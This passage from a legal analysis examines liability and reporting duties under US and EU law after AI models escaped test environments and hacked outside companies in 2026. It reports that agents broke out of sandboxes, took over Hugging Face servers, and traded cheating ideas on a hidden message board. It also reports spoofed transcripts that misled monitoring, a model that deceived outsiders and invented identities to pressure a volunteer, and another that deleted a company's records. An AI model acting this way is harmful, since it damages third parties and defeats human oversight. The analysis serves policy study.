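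The victim must also show one of five kinds of harm. As far as anyone knows, four of them, including physical injury and damage to certain government computers, do not apply to the Irregular cases. The fifth is a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The cost of an investigation counts, so a company that hires a forensic specialist could reach $5,000 quickly. Damage to ten or more computers can increase a criminal sentence but does not by itself allow a civil claim, so the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package would still have to prove their losses.

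The CFAA also bars civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. A developer would cite this against any complaint about how it trained its model. The bar is less relevant to a complaint about a badly configured network, and it does not affect negligence claims under state law. A victim has two years to sue under the CFAA, from either the act or the discovery of the damage.

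A federal appeals ruling makes the CFAA look less useful against AI companies. On 5 August, according to the Independent Tribune, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its CFAA claim against Perplexity, although a lower court had sided with Amazon. Perplexity's agents were working for human users who had their own accounts, so the decision has little bearing on a model that picks a stranger's database as its target. But it weakens the idea that a company violates the CFAA whenever its agent ignores a website owner's objections.

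California's own hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The computer's owner can sue over any damage or loss, without a $5,000 minimum. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent, though a developer that believed its network was closed had neither the knowledge nor the intent.

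Platforms may find it simpler to show a breach of contract than hacking. Lowenstein Sandler calls breach of contract possibly the most immediate legal basis for a claim when an agent breaks a website's terms of use. GitHub confirmed that an agent had done this in AISI's tests. Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI before it uploaded its package, so PyPI's operator could argue that the account's terms bound Anthropic. But US law on electronic contracts binds a person to what their software agrees to only if the software's action is legally attributable to that person, so Anthropic could dispute whether it had agreed to anything.

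### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants in civil cases from using the defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff.

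AB 316 directly addresses commentators' fear that nobody would be responsible for an attack that no human had chosen. It also covers unreleased models, because it applies to development and use as well as sale. Anthropic developed the models in its incidents, and removing the safeguards might count as modifying them. Irregular arguably used them when it ran the tests.

AB 316 takes away one defence but does not create a new claim. The affected company still has to prove negligence or a violation of some other law. The Independent Tribune points out that defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that somebody else shares the responsibility. They can also argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer sued over an Irregular test could not defend itself by blaming the model, but it could still argue that Irregular was responsible.

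The law therefore helps least with the question a contractor raises, which is how to divide responsibility between the developer and the evaluator. It prevents both companies from blaming the model, but each can still blame the other. This still helps the victim, for whom a dispute over each company's share is much better than a finding that neither is responsible.

AB 316 also doesn't remove the need to prove state of mind. If a hacking law requires that OpenAI knowingly caused access to a computer, the plaintiff still has to prove what people at OpenAI knew about the agents' actions, even though AB 316 bars the company from blaming the agents.

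### Losses that courts may not compensate

The hardest obstacle for an affected company may be that courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, because one careless act can cost a huge number of people money. Courts readily award damages for injuries and property damage, and for income lost as a result. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage recover income they lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area. California makes an exception where the parties have a special relationship, but a company with no connection to the test would struggle to show one.

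How this limit applies to a hack depends on whether data counts as property, which US courts disagree about. A company whose records a model changed or deleted has a reasonable argument that it suffered property damage. If the model only read the records, the company's spending on investigators and lawyers looks like a purely financial loss. The changes and deletions by Opus 4.7 that Anthropic disclosed only in September would therefore support a much better claim than the events it described in July.

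The losses are probably modest too. OpenAI's case had no known effect beyond one website's own data, and most of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package apparently existed to run suspicious packages safely. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. A negligence case against a large AI company would also need expert evidence on how the model and the test worked, which could easily cost more than the victim lost. A single victim with a small loss therefore has little reason to sue, even with a strong case.

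Some victims don't know they were hacked. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the company that caused an incident may hold the main record of it, and may not check that record until something else prompts it to, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic. If the model left no obvious traces, the victim depends on the developer to find the incident, identify the right business and tell it the truth.

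As the Independent Tribune explains, an affected company may also be sued by customers whose data a model copied, and by shareholders if the break-in lowers the company's value. A small business could have to pay its customers before trying to recover the money from the developer and the evaluator.

### Dividing one company's loss

This example applies these rules together to the company whose name matched Irregular's fictional target and whose records Opus 4.7 altered. Nobody has published what the attack cost the company, and all the sums and percentages here are invented.

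Suppose the company spent $50,000 on investigators, $20,000 on restoring its records and $10,000 on informing users, and lost $20,000 in sales while its server was down. Its total loss is $100,000. Suppose also that a court counts the altered records as property damage, so the company can claim all the losses that followed. The jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the evaluator, which left the network open and chose the name. It assigns 40 percent to the developer, which wrote a prompt without limits, removed the safeguards and never checked whether the test was isolated.

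| Situation | Developer bears | Evaluator bears | Affected company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, and their contract does not deal with the loss | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The evaluator has promised to cover the developer's losses | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The same promise, with a cap of $25,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 | $0 |
| The developer has promised to cover the evaluator's losses | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
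| The evaluator has only $10,000, and each defendant is liable for the whole loss | $90,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| The evaluator has only $10,000, and each defendant is liable only for its own share | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Business contracts often contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. It moves the cost between the developer and the evaluator, but it does not change the rights of the affected company, which never signed the contract and can still sue either of them. If the evaluator's indemnity is capped at $25,000, the developer recovers that much of its $40,000 share and bears the remaining $15,000.

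Irregular's contracts with the developers are not public, so nobody outside those companies knows which of the first four rows is most accurate. A large developer has the bargaining power to demand an indemnity from a startup. But a startup that runs thousands of dangerous simulations for several of the world's richest companies has good reason to insist on a low cap on its liability, or to ask for protection itself.

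In the last two rows the evaluator has run out of money, and the outcome depends on where the company sues. California makes each defendant liable for the victim's whole financial damages, so the developer would have to pay what the evaluator can't. It could later try to recover the difference from the evaluator, but would probably fail, and even an indemnity from the evaluator would be worth very little by then. Some other states, including Arizona and Florida, generally limit each defendant to its own share, so the victim would lose $50,000 there. Even in those states, if a court applied the rule on dangerous work and held the developer responsible for its contractor's negligence, the developer would owe the evaluator's share as well as its own.

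The victim's own mistakes would also reduce its damages. If its password was weak and a jury assigned it 10 percent of the fault, it could recover at most $90,000 in California. A defendant would surely argue this, because most of the models got in through basic weaknesses. The argument is fair against a company that ignored ordinary security, but weak security does not give anyone permission to delete the company's records.

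If the model had only read the data, the company might recover nothing for negligence from anyone, because its whole loss could count as purely financial. If the company had never noticed the break-in, it would have spent nothing on investigators but would still have lost sales and repaired its records, without knowing whom to blame. Either possibility is a greater danger to a small company than an evaluator that cannot pay.

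#### Insurance

A company with cyber insurance would usually claim on its own policy first. The insurer could then take over the company's right to sue the developer and the evaluator. That would make a lawsuit more likely, because an insurer can afford one and may have several customers with the same complaint. Irregular and the developers may also have liability insurance, but none has said whether its policies cover a model that attacks outsiders. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check their assumptions about insurance against the records they could produce after an incident.

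In November, Anthropic stated in the documents for its planned sale of shares that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint paraphrases most of that statement, and the Fund wants a court to stop Anthropic's work. The warning also has little bearing on a break-in that costs $100,000, which insurers can easily cover.

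### What has happened so far

By early December, no lawsuit appears to have become public, either against Irregular or by a company that a model reached through Irregular's networks. The companies involved may have settled privately, in which case the public may never learn who paid.

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic said in July that it was treating the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's statement goes further than Meta's, but it concerns repairs and doesn't offer compensation. It probably did little to weaken Anthropic's legal position, since American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove earlier negligence. The rule exists so that companies won't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

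Hugging Face had the clearest claim. It knew who had attacked it, it had spent money rebuilding its servers, and no contractor shared the blame. Yet in August its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, so a commercial motive is plausible, but he may have had other reasons.

#### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Wired that the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, and that he thought there were "structural reasons" for this. CNBC reported that the case appeared to be the first public one seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit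 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's hacking law and relies on AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint, agents had taken administrator control of OpenAI's internal package service by 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of its system to controlling machines across several server clusters in less than 13 hours. Some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were "out of scope and unethical".

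These facts would make a strong negligence case, but LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The agents' awareness doesn't prove that unless a court treats what an agent "knew" as the company's knowledge. The restart on 7 July is better evidence because it suggests that OpenAI's staff knew the service had failed once, but it doesn't suggest they knew agents would break into Hugging Face.

LASST also has to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge illegal business practices if they have lost money or property themselves. In its complaint, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, other organisations and the public about the hack instead of working on other projects. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that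 staff time a doctors' association had diverted to oppose an insurer's policy could count as such a loss. OpenAI can still argue that these briefings were part of LASST's normal work, because the group exists to work on AI safety.

The Unfair Competition Law doesn't allow private plaintiffs to claim damages, and LASST asks only for court orders and its lawyers' fees. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". If LASST wins, the decision could guide other courts in applying AB 316, but Hugging Face would receive no money.

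#### The other cases

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is more powerful because the state does not have to show that it lost anything. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

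The Unfair Competition Law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so losses of control in the complaint, OpenAI would owe at most about $200,000. If it counted every customer who read a misleading promise about safety, the total could be far higher. The penalties would go to public funds.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The other developers' disclosures support his claim that the problem is shared, but that is not a defence to negligence, and California's complaint also concerns what OpenAI told the public. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

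Only one of the lawsuits names the other developers whose models went astray in Irregular's networks. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. Irregular is not a defendant. The nonprofits' lawyers include Whitmer and Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow. The complaint lists other incidents in which models acted on their own, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want the court to freeze development of the most advanced models, which goes far beyond compensation for a few break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled as of 13 November.

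## Did US law require anyone to report the incidents?

US law probably did not require anyone to report the incidents. Three states have passed laws that make the developers of the most capable AI models report serious incidents, but only California's was in force in the summer of 2026, and it covers few incidents less serious than death, injury or catastrophe. The break-ins during Irregular's tests very likely fell outside it. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case, and the argument that the law covered it grew stronger as more facts came out.

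An incident reporting law requires a company to tell the government when something goes wrong, whether or not the company was at fault. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the usual reasons for such laws. AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and they may not want to publicise their failures. Reports of real incidents help officials prepare for future ones and can settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

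### What California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

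The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind | What has to happen | Did it happen in the 2026 tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model | Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changing or copying them, results in death or bodily injury | No |
| Catastrophe | A single incident contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage | No |
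| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable for Hugging Face, unlikely for Irregular's tests |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York allows only 72 hours to file a report, but according to Arnold and Llerena, all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. If the same hacks happened again in 2027, it would therefore be just as unclear whether the two new laws required anyone to report them.

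SB 53 addresses the two gaps that commentators complained about most, attacks without a human attacker and incidents before a product launches. Its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" and a model that evades its developer's control. The duty to report covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, and the report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

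Most of the 2026 incidents are too small to qualify. A hack that costs a small business $100,000 is 10,000 times too small to count as a catastrophe. Legislators chose this threshold deliberately. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill reduced certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Only the fourth kind of incident, deception, can still qualify before anyone is hurt.

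### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face attack fit the fourth category within days of OpenAI's announcement. The attack would have to meet every part of the definition, and they found each part uncertain.

The first part is deception. OpenAI's agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

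In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models had swapped ideas for cheating on a secret internal message board and had broken out again unnoticed two days after staff cleaned up the compromised system. This supports the argument for deception, though the agents may not have meant to hide the message board that staff overlooked. METR also found that some of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. If agents faked them to mislead OpenAI's monitoring, this part of the definition would be fairly easy to satisfy.

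The second part of the definition concerns the setting. SB 53 excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's exercises were designed to test whether a model could exploit weaknesses in practice targets, not whether it would deceive OpenAI or break into a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought this part of the definition was arguably met. The exclusion also appears only in the fourth category, so a developer could not use it to avoid reporting a death if a model killed somebody during a test.

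An incident that KQED describes comes closer to what the exclusion covers. In April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sandbox and report back. The model did so, then also worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which it hadn't been asked to do. The researcher had set out to elicit an escape, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the exclusion covers the extra steps.

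KQED may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, because the last part of the definition requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and an attack with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

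Evidence that has emerged since July makes the opposite view more plausible. Some 700 agents joined the attack, and according to California's lawsuit, agents gained administrator access to the system that holds OpenAI's own passwords and keys. The law does not require the incident itself to have caused great damage, and it lists evading a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe. But it does not define how large an increase in risk is "material", or what to compare the risk with. The Office of Emergency Services cannot easily fill this gap, because SB 53 lets it make rules on incident reporting only to recognise equivalent federal requirements. So the developer has to judge, at least at first, whether its own accident revealed a catastrophic risk.

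If the attack did qualify, OpenAI's deadline was probably 4 August, 15 days after its investigators connected the attack to its models. The state could argue for an earlier date, because an OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' activity in late May. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not show whether it filed a report under SB 53. Such reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will not start publishing anonymised, aggregated information about them until January 2027.

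### Irregular's tests and the deception rule

The Irregular cases are easier to classify because they probably don't meet the first part of the definition. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did deceive people when it published a malicious package, and in the AISI tests it invented identities to pressure a volunteer. But the people it deceived were outsiders, and SB 53 counts only deception "against the frontier developer".

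The models also had few controls to subvert. The network was already open in most cases, and the developers had switched off the cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 came closest to subverting a control when it got online with credentials it had found. But the network belonged to Irregular, so a court would have to decide whether a contractor's controls count as the developer's.

The exclusion for evaluations would not help the developers here either, since these tests also measured hacking. The incidents offer mixed evidence of catastrophic risk. Stuff (2026) reported in early August that models had recognised signs that the systems were real in several cases, and that only one had stopped as a result. Anthropic's later finding that its models were reckless makes this more worrying. Irregular argued that the break-ins revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models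 could exploit such a poorly protected website. That is a good argument about the models' skill, but it does not explain why some carried on after seeing those signs.

Nothing OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed about their models suggests deception, but too little is public to rule it out.

#### The contractor's position

SB 53 did not require Irregular to report, however serious the incident. The law places that duty on frontier developers, and building test networks does not make a company a frontier developer. New York and Illinois also place the duty on developers. SB 53 does not require an evaluator to tell the developer about an incident either, and the developer's 15 days to report start only when the developer discovers it. Irregular's contracts may require prompt notice, but they are not public.

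Irregular could have reported voluntarily. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. An affected company could use it too, if it knew what had happened. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

The law's whistleblower protection has a similar limit. A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees who assess critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or breaches of the law. An engineer at Irregular, a different company, appears to fall outside this protection, although California's general whistleblower law might help.

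A developer can take on reporting duties beyond those in the statute. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to report every escape from a sandbox, breaking that promise could bring the same penalty of up to $1 million.

### Data breaches and federal cyber rules

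Other American reporting laws cover hacking in general, but they mostly require the victim to report it. That is reasonable when the attacker is a criminal who won't report the hack, but it works less well when the attacker is a large company with detailed records and the victim may have noticed nothing.

Every US state has a law on data breaches. California's requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them, and since January 2026 the business has generally had 30 days to do so. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also notify the attorney general. The law covers a name together with information such as a social security number or medical information. It also covers an email address together with a password, but not an email address alone.

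The company that Opus 4.7 attacked might therefore have had to notify its users, depending on what was in the chat histories and credentials the model took. It could argue that a model is not an "unauthorised person", but the stolen data ended up in records held by Anthropic or Irregular, and both companies are legal persons. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini retrieved no information from the systems it entered. If so, the three companies probably did not have to notify anyone.

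In practice, a victim's duty to report depends on somebody telling it about the attack. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies Anthropic identified in July had not noticed Claude's intrusion. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, credited the disclosures to Anthropic's decision to search its own history and call the victims, and warned that such a response was not guaranteed. None of the reporting laws discussed here clearly required Anthropic to make those calls.

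The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of a substantial incident. It depends on detailed regulations from CISA, whose 2024 draft left out most small businesses. Like the breach laws, it places the duty on the organisation whose systems were hit, so it would not have required a developer or Irregular to report an incident on somebody else's systems.

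The Securities and Exchange Commission requires publicly traded companies, including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But the rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and information, and entering a few small companies' systems would hardly affect Alphabet's value.

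### What the companies disclosed without being forced to

Most of the public record on Irregular's tests therefore comes from voluntary disclosures. Anthropic announced its incidents within days of finding them, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed theirs about a week after hearing from Irregular in late July. Google said nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in the Wall Street Journal.

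Google had thought that the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says the hacks did no damage, that it notified the affected organisations, and that it has changed its testing procedures. Google was probably right about the law, and it also told the victims, which is what matters most to them.

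TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticized Google for keeping the hacks quiet "for months" and for naming neither the companies nor the version of Gemini involved. "Months" is a little harsh. The break-ins happened in May, but no evidence has emerged that Google knew before late July, which makes the delay about seven weeks. The complaint about missing details is stronger, because without them nobody outside Google can check its statement that there was no damage. Such statements can be incomplete, as with Anthropic's July account, which did not mention the records that Opus 4.7 changed and deleted.

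The delay also misled people about the other cases. KQED pointed out in July that Google DeepMind and Meta could have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and each company confirmed one within two months. Constantin observed that the press had covered these linked cases for months as separate breakouts.

Irregular's August report made this worse, because a reader would reasonably have concluded from it that no developers were involved beyond those that had already commented publicly. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Irregular had notified Google in July and later confirmed that Google's case involved the same problem. Irregular may have meant only the customers whose cases were already public, since elsewhere it referred to "some of the relevant parties".

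In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular had used a shared cause to count several break-ins as one incident. He also noted that Irregular's post gave no dates and no way to verify the promised improvements, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The article contrasts the post with AISI's report on its own tests, which named the models, counted the incidents, said when they were detected and promised an independent review. The article also says that Irregular did not reveal whether the affected outsiders had been told. This seems mistaken, because the post says that Irregular made sure they were notified, though it does not say who told them or when.

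Even if a duty like California's had covered the hacks, it would not have solved most of these problems. Google would have had to report by about mid-August, but only in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, so the public could still have learned about Gemini from the Wall Street Journal. At that time, neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified any regulator, according to The Record.

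### The case for wider reporting, and what it would cost

Arnold and Llerena object that the present laws require someone to establish that a model deceived its developer, or that an incident reveals a catastrophic risk, before a report is due. Officials need the details in that report to make those judgments. The laws also cover deaths and billion-dollar losses, but a government would hear about those anyway.

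The two authors would keep deception and loss of control as reasons to report an incident, but would not require either. They would also consider whether the incident is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Such incidents could involve unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or failures of safety or security. The authors also want laws to focus more on unreleased models, which are often more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

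This standard would have covered all the incidents in Irregular's tests. It might also cover too much, since nearly every cyber evaluation of a new model produces information about advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's automated search flagged 9.2 million records for closer review and ended with four incidents. An agency that received even a small fraction of such alerts would struggle to find the important ones. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model under test enters an outsider's system without permission. That would cover the same break-ins without anyone having to decide first what the model intended.

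The limited content of the reports is another weakness. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. Arnold and Llerena note that such a report could leave out how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the model had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had seen similar incidents before the one involving Hugging Face, but the public learned about the warnings in May and early July only because OpenAI later chose to describe them. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the reporting rules. Some bills now before Congress would also provide these powers, in different forms.

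Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but doesn't think the work is finished. He and Governor Gavin Newsom had worked on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, and he might have vetoed SB 53 too if it had included a broader duty to report.

A broader duty would also have drawbacks, most obviously the staff time it would take. That time is scarcest in the first days after an incident, when the same people are trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the emergency is over, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also argue that California-style reports are so short that companies could file many more of them. That is true, but it is in tension with their wish for much more detail.

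Confidentiality is harder to get right. A report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could still use, and an affected company may not want its customers to read about the break-in. SB 53 therefore keeps reports out of public view, but lets the state pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. It is stricter about developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which only state staff with a specific need may see. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these assessments may contain the information most relevant to national security, and federal officials are better placed than a state agency to act on it.

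The most serious objection is that companies might look less hard for problems. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its old test records has nothing to report. A duty attached to risk assessments has the same flaw unless the law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, because a company can report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set such a standard and let companies submit some information in anonymous, aggregated form, so that finding a problem does not automatically bring punishment.

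Voluntary disclosure also has this problem, perhaps in a worse form. Anthropic searched its records, published the least flattering details about its own models and received months of press coverage. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on OpenAI's admissions about losing control of its agents. Meta published far less than either company, and its victim has still not been publicly identified.

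## Does the EU AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The EU AI Act probably applies when a model that is already available in Europe breaks into a company during a test. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers unreleased models. The Act fits the 2026 incidents better than the US reporting laws do, because it can require a report without a death, a billion-dollar loss or a deceived developer. But it excludes testing done before a model reaches the market, which is when developers run many of their cyber evaluations.

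### Who has to report, and what

The duty to report applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not the company charges for it.

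A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by endangering public safety on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. California's threshold is ten times higher. Under *Article 2*, a provider can have its headquarters anywhere, so American developers count as providers of the models they offer in Europe.

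Article 55 gives these providers four duties. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A cyber evaluation is a form of adversarial testing, so the Act requires providers to run tests much like the ones that went wrong.

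The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. It sets no deadline in days for reporting one. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The deadlines below are from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

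| Harm | In the Act's definition? | Code's deadline for a first report | Nearest case in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days | None known |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of a model's weights | Not as a separate item | 5 days | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days | None |
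| Serious harm to a person's health | Yes | 15 days | None known |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days | Models read people's personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days | Opus 4.7 changed records and deleted an account |

The Code fits these incidents better than the Act does because it mentions cyberattacks. But a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's list of harms, so a developer could argue that it need not report a break-in that had none of the listed consequences. A signatory that ignored the five-day deadline would at least find it harder to use the Code as proof of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code and Meta has not. Article 55 still binds Meta, which must show the Commission another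 adequate way of complying.

A report under the Code contains much more than California's short form. The developer must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role and how the developer responded. It must also analyse the root cause, including what instructions the model had and which safeguards failed, and mention any related near misses it has detected. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

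#### How serious is serious?

The European Commission has published little about where the threshold lies for general-purpose models. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers only high-risk systems, a separate category for uses such as recruitment. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that, for those systems, the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. By that standard, deleting a user account that the company can restore from a backup would probably not count as serious, but deleting a production database that it could not restore might.

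The item on fundamental rights may be easier to satisfy. The Act requires harm to health and property to be serious, but it does not use that word for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law, so if a model copied the chat histories of people in the EU without a legal basis, a regulator could argue that this alone was a serious incident. This literal reading would cover even trivial breaches, so a court might well require a more substantial one.

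### The exclusion for testing

Article 2(8) takes "any research, testing or development activity" out of the Act if it happens before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for models in research, development or prototyping before release. According to Recital 25, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the aim was to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.)

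Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the Act does not cover these tests. Article 55 binds providers, a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the definition of a model excludes models still in development. Zhang concludes that the duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting all depend on release, and calls the exception fatal in light of the summer's events. Lawmakers had pictured a finished product, but the models that broke into companies were often unfinished.

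The exclusion does not affect other EU law, so data-protection rules still apply during a test. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The models were attacking real companies over the internet, but Irregular and the developers meant to run a simulation, and a test that reaches the real world by accident does not fit this definition well. Still, it would be odd if the Act covered a carefully planned field trial but not an uncontrolled one.

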